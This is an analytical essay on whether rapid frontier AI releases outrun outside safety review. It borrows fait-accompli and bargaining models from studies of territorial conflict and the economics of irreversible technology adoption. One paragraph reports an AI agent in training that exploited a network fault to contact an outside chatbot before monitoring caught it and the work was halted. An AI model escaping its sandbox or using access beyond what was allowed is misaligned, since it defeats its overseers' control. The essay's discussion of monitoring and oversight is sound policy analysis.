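# Deployment Speed as a Fait Accompli Against Frontier AI Safety Review

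## What a fait accompli is and how frontier models reach the public

A fait accompli (French for "accomplished fact") is a change that one party makes without permission, expecting others to accept it rather than take on the burden of undoing it. The term is used mainly in the study of conflict between states, usually for a small land grab. It may also describe what happens when companies release frontier AI models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability reached so far. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build these models and mostly choose their own release dates. Outside bodies need time to check a new model for dangerous abilities or weak safeguards. If many people already depend on the model by the time the review ends, or if copies of it have spread, a reviewer who finds a serious problem must either accept the problem or take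 on the heavy burden of reversing the release.

Whether quick releases really put reviewers in that position is an empirical question, and it needs a narrower definition than everyday speech supplies.

### Fait accompli, coercion and brute force

The political scientist Altman (2018), in *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence*, uses a robbery to distinguish a fait accompli from brute force and coercion. An armed robber who wants a man's wallet can shoot him and take it, which is brute force. He can point the gun and demand the wallet, which is coercion, the use of a threat to obtain consent. Or he can snatch the wallet and bet that the man won't attack him to get it back, which is a fait accompli. Altman gives a historical example of each. Iraq conquered Kuwait by force in 1990. Germany obtained the Sudetenland from Czechoslovakia in 1938 by threatening to attack. Russia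 took Crimea in 2014 and bet that neither Ukraine nor NATO would fight to recover it.

The victim of a fait accompli can still resist, but resisting now demands more than accepting the loss. Altman adds that the tactic works only for limited gains, presumably because a victim who loses enough will fight. Challengers today more often seize small regions and then try to avoid war, according to *Dan Altman* (2026), the Dickey Center's notice of his book *Taking Territory*.

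A fait accompli doesn't require military force. Jackson (2016), in *Grappling with the Fait Accompli*, counts Egypt's nationalisation of the Suez Canal in 1956 as a case, though it involved no threat. He adds that a fait accompli can come in one decisive step or in slices, each too small to provoke a response. He borrows a useful phrase from the political scientist Oran Young: "the initiative that forces the opponent to initiate". Until a model is released, the developer has to act to change the status quo, but after release, whoever objects has to act to change it.

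The comparison is imperfect. A contributor to War on the Rocks, a security-policy outlet, complains that defence analysts already use "fait accompli" as a blanket term for quite different strategies, and people writing about AI policy could easily make the same mistake. Russia had no right to Crimea, whereas a company that releases a model often breaks no rule, because none required it to ask permission. Developers and reviewers also aren't enemies like states at a disputed border, and developers sometimes invite the reviewers in. But both cases involve a unilateral change that leaves others to choose between accepting it and attempting a difficult reversal.

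### From training to retirement

A frontier model passes through several stages before most people hear of it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides them into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A Japanese press report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), adds that a model has to pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. An internal safety advisory group may check these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. Other companies arrange the process differently but follow roughly the same order.

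During **training**, the developer adjusts the model's parameters on huge amounts of data, then usually refines it by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards success. In practice the developer is the one that can stop this stage. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and that its largest planned run remained on hold. OpenAI staff must also pause any activity that sets off a highest-priority alert, unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. By September the company had gone further, with *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calling for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues.

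Companies make these rules for themselves, and not every company has them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve safety policies that developers had published by December 2025. Eight set conditions for halting development, and nine for halting deployment.

**Internal deployment.** Next, the company's own staff start using the model. At OpenAI, this means the model leaves its isolated research environment and can reach the internet, internal Slack messages and the company's source code. OpenAI describes this as a large change in risk, 日本時事新聞 reports. The developer can still cut off access. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that, in one case from July 2026, the company paused access to a long-running model after limited internal use exposed new kinds of failure that its pre-deployment tests had missed.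 Outsiders have much less control at this stage and may not know that the model exists. The primer *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) found that governance of internal deployment appeared to be absent, and warned that competition might lead companies to hold back public releases and keep their best systems in-house. Delaying public release does nothing to prevent harm that starts inside the company.

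**Outside testing.** The developer may let outside evaluators, public or private, test the model. For example, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November 2026 that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would examine the alignment, safeguards and monitoring of OpenAI's models in a secure environment on the company's premises. Evaluators can report problems, and can publish them if their agreement with the developer allows it, but they normally have no authority to delay the release.

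**Preview for selected partners.** Some models then go to a small group of customers. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) describes President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, under which participating developers give the US government access to certain models for up to 30 days before "trusted partners" receive them. Later that month, OpenAI restricted a new model at the administration's request, and the administration approved a limited release of Anthropic's strongest cybersecurity model, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (AsiaOne, 2026). *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reported that officials would approve access to the OpenAI model, GPT-5.6, customer by customer. A government can therefore slow this step by asking, at least while the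 company is willing to comply.

At **public release**, customers or the general public can start using the model, and the developer usually publishes a system card, which describes the model's tests and safeguards. The developer can withdraw a hosted model, which runs on servers the developer controls or rents. Governments can sometimes force a withdrawal, as the US government did in the June 2026 recall of Claude Fable 5. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, and nobody can recall those copies. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) explains that this is why the EU's voluntary code of practice steers developers of open-weight models towards safeguards before release.

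**Updates and retirement.** Developers keep changing a model after its release. They may retrain it, connect it to new tools or adjust the filters around it, so an evaluator who tested the launch version hasn't necessarily tested the one in use three months later. The developer of a hosted model eventually switches it off on a date it chooses, though users who rely on the model may object. When a developer retires an open-weight model, it stops supporting the model, but copies that others have downloaded can keep running.

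### Who has to respond, and what they lack first

Evaluators need to run a model to find its flaws, and the company being tested usually decides whether they can. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that neither company would give new models to the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. It was the second time within a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one.

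Regulators need legal power, but the US framework for testing models' hacking abilities, which the White House finalised in August 2026, is voluntary (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). The legal scholar Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, finds no federal regime in the United States for stopping an AI system, and nothing in Executive Order 14409 that settles who may order a halt to a deployment. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, finds it also unclear who would use the "kill switches" that lawmakers have proposed, what they would shut off, and when using them would be justified.

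Perez also tried to measure what is missing when nobody stops a harmful AI system. Two language models from different laboratories coded some 1,400 incidents of AI harm under a protocol he had fixed in advance. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents he kept, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible, the obstacle was mostly legal or institutional for informational, economic and societal harms, and mostly technical for physical harms and for agentic systems, which act in the world with some independence. His incidents cover many kinds of AI, so the proportions may not hold for frontier releases, but they are a reason not to assume that more time is always what reviewers need.

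The public, which here includes businesses, researchers and anyone else a release affects, needs to know that a model is coming, what tests it has undergone and what rules apply to it. Without that information, people can't object to how the model is reviewed. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, September 2026) reported that the White House had not published its review framework, that a coalition from left and right wanted it to, and that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview.

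### Lock-in time against response time

Speed alone does not make a release a fait accompli. A company could release a model every week without harming review, provided that reviewers could still undo a bad release without too great a burden. Whether a release becomes a fait accompli depends on two durations. *Response time* is how long a reviewer needs to notice a problem, confirm it, decide what to do and act. *Lock-in time* is how long after release it takes until undoing the release would burden the reviewer or society more than the expected benefit justifies.

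On 20 September 2026, according to 日本時事新聞, an AI agent in training at OpenAI exploited a fault in a network setting and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system caught this within 15 minutes, a person began checking three minutes later, and the company stopped the work two and a half hours after that. Most of the delay came after the person had started checking, although OpenAI's central control system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI was acting on its own machines, whereas a regulator would also have to obtain the evidence, find a legal basis and perhaps defend the order in court.

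Early access changes the arithmetic. Let *R* be the response time, counted from the day the reviewer first gets the model. Let *W* be the testing window, the time the reviewer has before public release, and let *L* be the lock-in time, counted from public release. The release outruns review when

*R* > *W* + *L*

For a reviewer without early access, *W* is zero and the condition is that lock-in time is shorter than response time. As an invented example, suppose a regulator needs 40 days, has a 10-day testing window before launch, and faces a release that will become too difficult to undo 60 days after launch. Counting from the start of testing, the regulator finishes on day 40 and the release locks in on day 70. There is no fait accompli, even though the company moved quickly and the review ended well after launch. If the developer instead publishes the model's weights at launch, lock-in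 comes almost immediately and the regulator finishes about 30 days too late.

Lock-in time also depends on how serious the problem is. A flaw that could help someone build a biological weapon justifies a far more expensive recall than a tendency to give bad tax advice. The same release might therefore lock in within days if the problem is minor but stay reversible for a year if it is grave. As in Altman's point about limited gains, a fait accompli survives when contesting it isn't worth the trouble.

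If a regulator has no power to act, its response time is infinite and the inequality holds for every release, slow or fast. A six-month delay would leave that regulator just as powerless, so speed is not to blame. Attributing the outcome to speed therefore also requires showing that the review would have ended in time if the developer had waited.

In *Who Can Say No?*, McKee (2026) proposes something close to this comparison. He defines an AI system as under control only if a specific person can detect serious problems, challenge the decision behind them, stop the system and reverse what was done, and would face consequences for failing to act. He also wants two published clocks, one for time to build and one for time to check. Comparing them would show whether review is falling behind. It wouldn't quite settle whether a release is a fait accompli, because a developer can build faster than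 others check while every release remains easy to withdraw.

### Pre-emption and haste

A developer might choose a release date because it knows the release will be locked in before anyone can respond. This deliberate pre-emption fully fits the definition of a fait accompli. Another developer might rush because a rival is about to launch, without considering reviewers at all. Reviewers still can't respond in time, but strictly speaking this is only the effect of a fait accompli, since the developer isn't counting on anyone's acquiescence.

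The distinction between calculation and haste matters more for blame and remedies. A penalty could deter a company that has calculated the advantage of outrunning review. Haste under competition probably calls for a rule that holds every competitor back for the same period, because a company that waits alone falls behind. According to McKee, the leaders of the largest frontier laboratories said publicly in September 2026 that capabilities were improving too fast and that none of them could slow down alone. That sounds like haste, but it is weak evidence because a company that did rely on slow reviewers would have every reason to describe its position the same way. OpenAI's pauses in training are some evidence against a general policy of outrunning review, but they concern its own safeguards and don't show how it treats outsiders' deadlines. Proof of intent would have to come from internal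 documents, testimony, or a pattern, such as a developer moving launches earlier after learning when reviews will end.

### What different kinds of evidence can settle

Formal models can establish when acting first is better than waiting for more information, but only under assumptions that an actual developer may not meet. The history of land grabs supplies real outcomes, including cases in which the victim fought back and won. But the success rates come from disputes between states with armies and contested borders, and it would be rash to apply them to a software launch.

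Measured testing windows are more direct evidence because they give *W* itself. A short window proves little by itself, because five days may be plenty for a narrow test but far too few for a broad one. Legal texts show who may delay or withdraw a model and on what grounds, but an agency can hold a power for years without the staff or the will to use it.

A release that somebody stopped or reversed is stronger evidence, since it shows that a response was still possible in that case and for that problem. But these cases are probably overrepresented, because successful recalls make the news, while a reviewer who found a flaw too late and let it go may never mention it. Signs of lock-in, such as downloads or businesses built around one model, indicate that reversal is getting harder, but it is much less clear when reversal would do more harm than good. Experience in other regulated industries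 can show that companies survive a compulsory wait. How long a wait frontier AI needs depends on how fast its reviewers work and how fast its products lock in, and we can't determine either from a drug trial or a merger review.

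## Models of acting first and of waiting to learn

Game theorists have worked out when it helps to act before an opponent can respond, and economists have worked out when a society should hold back a technology until it knows more about the technology's potential harms. Fast AI releases raise both problems, since a reviewer may learn too little before a release to object to it and may find it too hard to undo afterward.

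### Leaving the other side the last chance

The economist Thomas Schelling gave the classic account of moving first in *Arms and Influence* (1966). He argued that when both sides dread a collision, the advantage often goes to the side that sets up the situation it wants and leaves the other with the last clear chance to avoid the collision. For example, two drivers might approach a single-lane bridge from opposite ends. If one drives onto the bridge and stalls there, that driver has no decision left to make, and the other has to brake or cause a crash. The stalled driver gains this advantage without being stronger or braver.

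The advantage can pass to the other side. In 1948 Soviet forces blocked the land routes into West Berlin, and the Western powers would have had to use force to reopen them. They flew supplies in instead, which left Soviet commanders to choose between shooting at transport planes and letting them land.

People tend to blame whoever had the last chance to avoid harm. *Salami Tactics* (2021), a study of how states expand without setting off a major war, points out that a state trying to take back what was seized from it knows that it would be the one to start any resulting war. A regulator that withdraws a popular AI model is in a similar position. Customers will notice that the regulator switched the model off, and may not care that the developer released it before anyone had finished checking it.

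Schelling's tactic works only if the other side prefers to back down. Baliga and Sjöström (2017), in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, formalize his ideas in a bargaining game. If conflict would do little damage and moving first brings a large advantage, one side's toughness makes the other tougher too. Otherwise, it makes the other side more inclined to yield. A developer who pre-empts a regulator should therefore expect the regulator to acquiesce if suspending the model would be painful, and to suspend it if doing so would be easy.

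Each small step that goes unpunished also makes the defender's commitment to respond look weaker, a point Jackson takes from Schelling's account of "salami tactics". A developer that widened access to a model a little every week could weaken a regulator's commitment in the same way, even without intending to.

### Why seize when you could bargain?

None of this explains why anyone would seize something instead of negotiating for it. Seizing it is costly and might start a war, so both sides should prefer an agreement that gives the challenger the same gain without the cost. The political scientist Ahmer Tarar examined this puzzle in *A Strategic Logic of the Military Fait Accompli* (2016).

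His model has two players, a satisfied state and a dissatisfied one, who dispute something divisible, such as a strip of territory. Hastey (2020) explains in *Faits Accomplis in the Shadow of Shifting Power* that the dissatisfied state can either open negotiations or try to seize part of the territory, and that the balance of power stays fixed. If it seizes territory, the satisfied state must accept the loss or fight. As Jackson summarises the argument, the problem with negotiating is that the dissatisfied state doesn't believe its opponent will refrain from military preparations in the meantime. Those preparations could make a later seizure harder or impossible.

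An invented example shows how this prevents a bargain that both sides want. Suppose the challenger could seize 30 units of territory today and lose the equivalent of 5 in doing so, for a net gain of 25. The defender would rather lose the 30 than fight. Both would do better if the defender handed over 27 instead. But once talks begin, the defender can move troops to the border, which would cut the challenger's gain from a seizure to 10. The defender would then need to offer barely more than 10. The challenger foresees this, so it seizes the territory at once.

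Game theorists call this a commitment problem. The defender would gladly promise in advance not to reinforce the border, but it would gain by breaking the promise, so the promise is worthless. Seizing beats bargaining when

*T* − *C* > *B*

where *T* is the amount the challenger can take without provoking a war, *C* is the cost of taking it, and *B* is the best deal available once the defender has prepared. In the example, 30 − 5 is more than 10. If a third party could enforce the defender's promise, *B* would rise to 27 and the challenger would negotiate.

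If a developer tells a regulator in March that it plans to release a model in May, the regulator can use the two months to test the model, which both may want. It can also use them to prepare an order blocking the release. A developer that doubts the regulator will use early notice only for testing may therefore keep quiet until launch day, even if it isn't reckless and has nothing against testing.

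How much a challenger takes depends on what it knows. Hastey describes an earlier model by James Fearon in which a challenger that knows the defender's limits seizes just less than the defender would fight over. If those limits are private, the defender has a reason to exaggerate its resolve and the challenger has a reason to understate its own, which makes bargaining harder.

Hastey then lets the balance of power change. A rising state gains strength at a steady rate, and in each round its declining rival can attack or offer some territory. The rising state can accept the offer, attack, or seize territory with smaller losses than war would bring. If it seizes territory, the declining state can accept or fight. Hastey finds that even a modest shift in power can trigger a seizure if the losses from seizing are small enough. The possibility of a seizure also makes the declining state more willing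 to attack early, because continued bargaining is worth less to it. The declining state may do better still by conceding what the rising state would have gained from a seizure, minus the losses from seizing, and keeping the rest.

### When it becomes too late to reverse a release

A regulator's position can erode in a similar way after a release, as more people come to depend on the model. Suppose that reversing the release has a fixed cost *F*, for legal work and disruption, plus a cost that grows by *g* every day. Let *H* be the expected harm that a reversal would avoid. On day *t*, reversal is worth it as long as

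*H* > *F* + *gt*

Lock-in therefore comes on day (*H* − *F*)/*g*.

The numbers in this example are invented. Let the harm be 100 and the fixed cost of a recall 20, in any common unit. If reliance adds 2 a day to the cost of a recall, lock-in comes on day 40. If it adds 8 a day, lock-in comes on day 10. Suppose a regulator has no early access and takes 28 days to respond. With slow growth, it's ready 12 days before lock-in, and a recall would cost 76 to avoid a harm of 100. With fast growth, the same recall would cost 244, and a sensible regulator would let the release stand. The regulator would need either a testing window of a little over 18 days or a response time of less than 10 days to act in time.

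The flaw and the regulator are the same in both cases, so the only difference between a reviewable release and a fait accompli is how fast reliance on the model grows. Developers have some influence over this growth. For instance, they could slow it by starting with a small group of customers, or speed it up by switching the model on by default in a product that millions already use.

Treating *H* as fixed makes the regulator's position look stronger than it is. A recall can't prevent harm that has already happened, so its benefit may shrink as the review goes on. If the benefit shrinks by 1 a day, lock-in comes after about 27 days in the slow case instead of 40, just before the regulator is ready.

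Suppose the expected harm of 100 is a 50% chance of a harm of 200. With fast growth, even proof on day 28 comes too late, because avoiding a harm of 200 doesn't justify a cost of 244. On day 9, with nothing proved, a recall would cost only 92 and avoid an expected harm of 100. The regulator should therefore recall the model early, on suspicion, or not at all. If it recalls many models on evidence of this kind, half of them will turn out to be harmless. Recalling on suspicion resembles the early attack by Hastey's declining state. It also gives developers a reason to dislike fast lock-in, which gives regulators a reason to act before they're sure.

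### From states to firms

A regulator differs from a threatened state in several ways, most of which make pre-emption harder. One is legal authority. A state that loses territory usually has no court that can order its return, whereas a regulator may be able to fine a developer or get a court to enforce a recall. Where a regulator has these powers, fines raise *C* in Tarar's condition, and a clear power to recall lowers *F* in the reversal inequality.

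Regulators and developers also deal with each other repeatedly. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a developer gains 20 by releasing a model before a review ends, but then loses 3 on every later release because the regulator treats it more strictly. Those future losses add up to 27 if the developer values each release at 90% of the one before it, so pre-emption is not worthwhile, but at 80% they add up to only 12, and it is. A company that thinks the next release will decide the whole market has little reason to worry about its reputation with regulators. The regulator might also protect its own reputation by reversing a release at a loss to discourage other developers, although in the fast case above the deterrent effect would have to be worth at least 144.

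Developers may share some of the regulator's aims. A release can benefit both the developer and the public, and a disaster would hurt both, whereas in the models of territorial conflict one state's gain is the other's loss. A developer may therefore volunteer bad news that a hostile state would hide. How often it does so will depend on how much of the harm it would bear itself.

Recalling a model is harder than retaking lost land in one respect. A state that retakes land bears the burden itself, but when a regulator recalls a model, much of the burden falls on users who had no part in the dispute. They can complain, sue or lobby, and this pressure may lead the regulator to abandon a recall even when leaving the model in use would do much more harm than recalling it.

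Tarar's commitment problem probably applies to firms better than anything else in these models, since it requires only a reviewer whose position improves with advance notice. The conclusions about when wars start are much less useful here, because a regulator and a developer have less destructive ways to fight than war.

### Rival developers

The games so far have a single challenger, but frontier developers also compete with one another. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled that competition in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Several teams race to build the first extremely powerful AI. Each has a fixed level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The probability that the winner's AI causes a disaster is one minus the winner's safety level. The teams may also feel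 some enmity, *e*. When *e* is 0, a team is as happy with a rival's safe victory as with its own, and when *e* is 1, it finds a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose everyone can see that the leading team is ahead by an amount *d*, and that the leader chooses safety *s*. The runner-up can win only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *d*, which would also be its chance of a good outcome. If it lets the leader win, it values the outcome at *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is enmity. It will overtake if *s* − *d* is larger, so the leader must keep its safety at or below *d*/*e* to win. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the limit is 0.4, which means a 60% chance of disaster. With enmity of 1, the chance is 80%.

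Adding teams makes the race more dangerous, partly because the top two are then likely to be closer together. Surprisingly, the danger also grows when teams know more about their own and one another's capabilities, because a leader that sees a rival close behind has to cut its safety level.

The model describes haste rather than deliberate pre-emption. It rests on the strong assumptions that there is one race, the winner takes everything, and safety only slows a team down. Real developers release many models, and some of their customers will pay for a safer one. The model is therefore more persuasive about the direction of competitive pressure than about its size.

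### The value of keeping a choice open

Even a regulator with full power to delay a release has to decide whether delay is worth it. This difficulty is called the Collingridge dilemma, after David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, control is easy, but people know too little about the harms to justify it. By the time they understand the harms, the technology is so entrenched that control is slow and expensive. Gans (2024), in *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, proposes getting around this by running small experiments that expose harms while there's still time to limit the damage.

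Collingridge didn't say how fast knowledge grows or control decays, so his dilemma can support a delay of a week or of a generation. Economists had already made part of the problem precise. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area when development is permanent and better information about its harms will arrive later. They showed that a positive expected benefit doesn't by itself justify going ahead, even for a planner who is indifferent to risk. Building now gives up the chance to use the new information, and the planner has to subtract the value of that chance from the expected benefit.

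This invented version concerns an AI model that will be useful for two periods. The model has an 80% chance of being harmless, with a gain of 10 per period, and a 20% chance of being harmful, with a net loss of 30 per period. The expected gain is 2 per period, so releasing it looks worthwhile. The table gives the expected total over both periods if it becomes clear at the end of the first whether the model is harmful, either with the passage of time or only through use. Withdrawing the model, where that's possible, adds no loss.

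| What reveals the harm | Can the release be undone? | Release now | Wait one period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | No | 4 | 8 |
| Time | Yes | 10 | 8 |
| Use | No | 4 | 2 |
| Use | Yes | 10 | 2 |

The top row is Arrow and Fisher's case. A planner who waits releases the model only if it's harmless, and expects to gain 8 instead of the 4 from releasing at once. If the planner waited but learned nothing, the expected gain would be 2. The difference of 6 between waiting with and without learning is the value of being able to use the information, which Arrow and Fisher called quasi-option value. In the other three rows, releasing at once is better.

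Learning whether the technology is harmful can't hurt this planner, who is free to ignore the information. This is consistent with the racing model, in which the danger increases when teams learn how capable their rivals are. Publishing safety test results could therefore help even if publishing each developer's position in the race did not.

### How slowly should a society adopt AI?

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply the same reasoning to a whole economy. In their model, many sectors can switch from an old technology to a new one that grows faster but may lead to a disaster. If a disaster comes, some sectors that have switched will be unable to go back. As time passes without one, society becomes more confident that no disaster will come, at a rate that doesn't depend on how many sectors have switched.

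A planner in this economy should introduce the technology gradually, starting with the sectors where it could do the least damage, and should usually speed up only after becoming fairly sure that no disaster is coming. If the possible damage is large, a faster-growing technology should eventually spread more slowly because, under the model's assumptions, a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. Also, when growth is fast, most of the benefit lies far in the future, so a short delay sacrifices little of it.

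Private firms adopt too quickly because they ignore part of the harm they might do to others. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a separate tax for each sector could correct this. A uniform tax generally couldn't, because it can't change the order in which sectors adopt. The sectors most dangerous to society may also be the most profitable. For instance, social media companies might profit from AI-made disinformation that damages democracy. Temporarily banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors would be better than doing nothing.

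Their numerical example starts with a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, and an average wait of 20 years if it is. Half the sectors using the technology can't switch back. Full adoption then takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8%.

This supports a short review less than it first appears to. In the example, the estimated chance of disaster falls from 20% to 19.2% over the first year, but only to about 19.94% in the first 28 days. The planner learns almost nothing from four weeks without bad news, so a four-week hold on a release has to be justified by what evaluators can find by testing during that time. Acemoglu and Lensman are also writing about adoption across an economy, which a regulator could slow after a model's release by restricting how hospitals or banks use it.

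### When use teaches more than waiting

Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early adoption might help people learn about misuse. Gans (2024) focuses on this possibility in his reply, *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. He compares "lab learning", in which harms come to light without any adoption, with learning by doing, in which the chance of discovering a harm rises with the number of people using the technology. In his model, a planner chooses how widely to adopt AI in each of two periods.

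If adoption is reversible and people learn by doing, the planner should adopt faster than it would if it couldn't learn. With the payoffs in the table above, a planner who learned nothing should release the model only if the chance of harm was below 25%. If use reveals whether the model is harmful and withdrawal is free, the planner should release it at any risk below 40%, even if that means accepting an expected loss in the first period in order to learn.

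Irreversibility complicates this, because wider use reveals more but also locks in more users if the model proves harmful. With a 20% chance of harm, the best choice in Gans's set-up is to release the model to about two-thirds of its potential users in the first period, which is slower than a planner who couldn't learn would go. With a 26% chance of harm, a planner who couldn't learn would never release the model, but one who can learn should start with just under half of the users. So learning by doing can justify more caution or less, depending on how the planner rated the technology at the outset.

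With lab learning, Gans finds no reason to adopt early for the sake of information. If adoption is irreversible, he agrees with Acemoglu and Lensman that an optimistic planner should hold back. They disagree mostly about how people discover harms, which surely varies with the harm. Gans notes that a laboratory can miss effects that depend on how people change their behaviour. A test before release might show that a chatbot makes school essays harder to assess but miss the new ways of learning that develop over several years. By contrast, before a model's release, an evaluator can ask it for help with a biological weapon, and public use would be a terrible way to learn about that danger.

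Gans's argument for speed also depends on withdrawal being possible, and in his reversible case withdrawal costs nothing. In the fast case of the reversal example, withdrawal is worth its cost for only ten days. If users take a month to expose a harm, the regulator will learn about it after withdrawal has stopped being worthwhile. Faster adoption can make this worse, because the growth in use that exposes the harm also hastens lock-in.

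*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines both kinds of learning. A firm decides at each date how far to scale up a technology and can't scale it back down. The firm may know more than the regulator, and may care less about harm or more about success than society does. The regulator doesn't know exactly what the firm knows or wants. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that an "adaptive speed limit" gives the regulator the best worst-case guarantee. At each date the regulator caps the scale at the level it would choose if it controlled the technology itself, and it updates the cap as information arrives. The firm may go slower. Roughly, a firm that is keener on the technology than society is will hold back only when it expects to learn something worth waiting for, and then society gains from the wait too.

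Koh and Sanguanmoo also address a problem close to Tarar's. A regulator may announce a strict rule and later lose the incentive to enforce it, particularly once the technology has spread. Firms that expect this will ignore the announcement. With finitely many levels of technology, the adaptive speed limit is the only rule that both provides the worst-case guarantee and remains in the regulator's interest at every later stage. But they assume the regulator can enforce the cap, which they model as an infinite penalty for exceeding it. Tarar's challenger faces no such penalty, so it can profit by moving before its opponent is ready.

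## The record of faits accomplis between states

Tarar's model explains why a state might seize land before its opponent can prepare, but not how often states do this or succeed. The best evidence comes from Altman, who has spent more than a decade compiling a record of attempts to take territory since 1918.

### How Altman counts

Altman codes attempts to conquer a whole state as brute force, cessions under threat as coercion, and attempts to conquer a small part of a state, which he calls land grabs, as faits accomplis. The rule is workable because historians can usually establish how much territory an army tried to take. But his definition of a fait accompli also requires the challenger to hope that its victim will relent, and the size of the territory is only a rough guide to that hope. The rule would presumably code the seizure of a border village as a fait accompli even if the army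 expected a war.

In his doctoral thesis, *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*, Altman (2015) found that states gain territory far more often by seizing it than by threatening another state until it gives the territory up. His article *By Fait Accompli, Not Coercion* (2017) lists more than a hundred land grabs since 1918 and little more than a dozen cessions under a public threat. Private threats are harder to document than military occupations, so the real gap may be narrower, but it would take many secret threats to close it.

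In *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (2020), Altman writes that states turned to small seizures after 1945. Before then, a challenger often started a war and then tried to occupy a large territory. In *Defining and Deterring Faits Accomplis* (2022), the US Army officer Colas cites Altman's data, which include 65 limited seizures since 1945 and four attempts to absorb a whole state by force, including North Vietnam's conquest of the South and Iraq's failed annexation of Kuwait.

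Many scholars credit the decline of conquest to a norm of territorial integrity, the shared belief that borders shouldn't change by force. Altman doubts this, partly because seizures of small, thinly populated and undefended places haven't declined. He thinks states have become wary of starting wars but are still willing to take land. O'Mahoney (2024), in *The Ripple Effects of the Illegitimacy of War*, also finds the norm an inadequate explanation, and points out that other states often refuse to recognise these seizures as legal. A seizure can therefore last for years without legal recognition.

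### Small prizes in ambiguous places

Seizures are small partly because, as in the bargaining models, a challenger takes less than the defender would fight over. Ambiguity is another reason. In his thesis, Altman treats a crisis as a contest between a defender who draws red lines and a challenger who looks for gaps in them. He calls these gaps gray areas, and his data cover two geographical kinds: islands that lie awkwardly between two states' core territories, and borders whose course is unclear. Two-thirds of all land grabs since 1918 targeted one or the other, though such places surely make up a far smaller share of the territory that states could have tried to seize.

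Suppose two countries both claim a ridge, and one sends soldiers to occupy it. The other can't easily prove that anyone crossed its border. Its allies can call it a local dispute, and its government can back down without breaking a clear promise to defend the ridge. If the soldiers had occupied an undisputed town, the crossing would be easier to prove, and both of those responses would be harder. Altman found that seizures in gray areas were more effective at making a gain without provoking war, which makes them more likely.

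Altman and Lee (2022), in *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate*, argue that neither the material value of the land nor ethnic ties to it can explain most territorial faits accomplis since 1945. They argue that states more often seize territory to be seen seizing it, often because of military officers' career incentives. Altman's 2026 book, *Taking Territory*, covers 175 conquest attempts between 1918 and 2024. According to the Dickey Center, he traces many land grabs to image, domestic politics and officers' ambitions.

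If a general gains from a seizure that harms his own country, a threat against the country may not deter him. Game theory usually leaves out this possibility because it treats the state as a single player.

### How the gambles turned out

Altman's figures for islands are the clearest. By 2018 he had counted 36 island seizures since 1918, or 28 if repeats count once. Only Argentina's seizure of the Falkland Islands in 1982 led to war. No third country fired a shot to defend the victim in any of the seizures.

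Faits accomplis can lead to war. Island seizures are probably less likely to do so, since many islands have few inhabitants or none. Colas writes that land grabs in general frequently end in armed conflict, and Altman's book attributes many of the wars since 1945 to miscalculated faits accomplis. Altman also notes that, up to 2018, nuclear powers had fought each other only twice: China and the Soviet Union over Zhenbao Island in 1969, and India and Pakistan at Kargil in 1999. Even if faits accomplis only sometimes start wars, they can account for many wars if states use them often and rarely attempt anything larger.

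Outcomes vary just as much. By Colas's account, Russia took Crimea, some 10,000 square miles with two million inhabitants, with a single Ukrainian casualty, and it still holds the peninsula. Argentina seized the Falklands but lost them after about ten weeks. Colas concludes from Altman's research that a vigorous military response during a seizure is often enough to make it fail. But "often" is imprecise, and governments are more likely to respond vigorously where they expect to win, so some of the apparent benefit of responding may come from having had a strong position to begin with.

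### Soldiers as a tripwire

If victims tend to acquiesce, a defender might try to remove its own option to do so by stationing a tripwire force, a body of troops too small to stop or even much delay an attack. An attacker would have to kill some of them, and their deaths should push their government into a larger war. Schelling's answer to what such a force could do was "Bluntly, they can die," and his example was the Western garrison in West Berlin, some 12,000 soldiers surrounded by Soviet and East German forces.

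Reiter and Poast (2021) argue in *The Truth About Tripwires* that this idea has two flaws. First, soldiers' deaths don't reliably lead to war. The United States withdrew from Beirut after losing peacekeepers there in 1983, and from Mogadishu after losing soldiers there in 1993. In October 1941, attacks on two American destroyers killed 126 Americans, but President Roosevelt ordered no retaliation. Second, an attacker who expects retaliation may try to finish the seizure before it arrives. Once the attacker holds a mountain range or an island, the defender faces a harder fight to get it back and may decide against trying.

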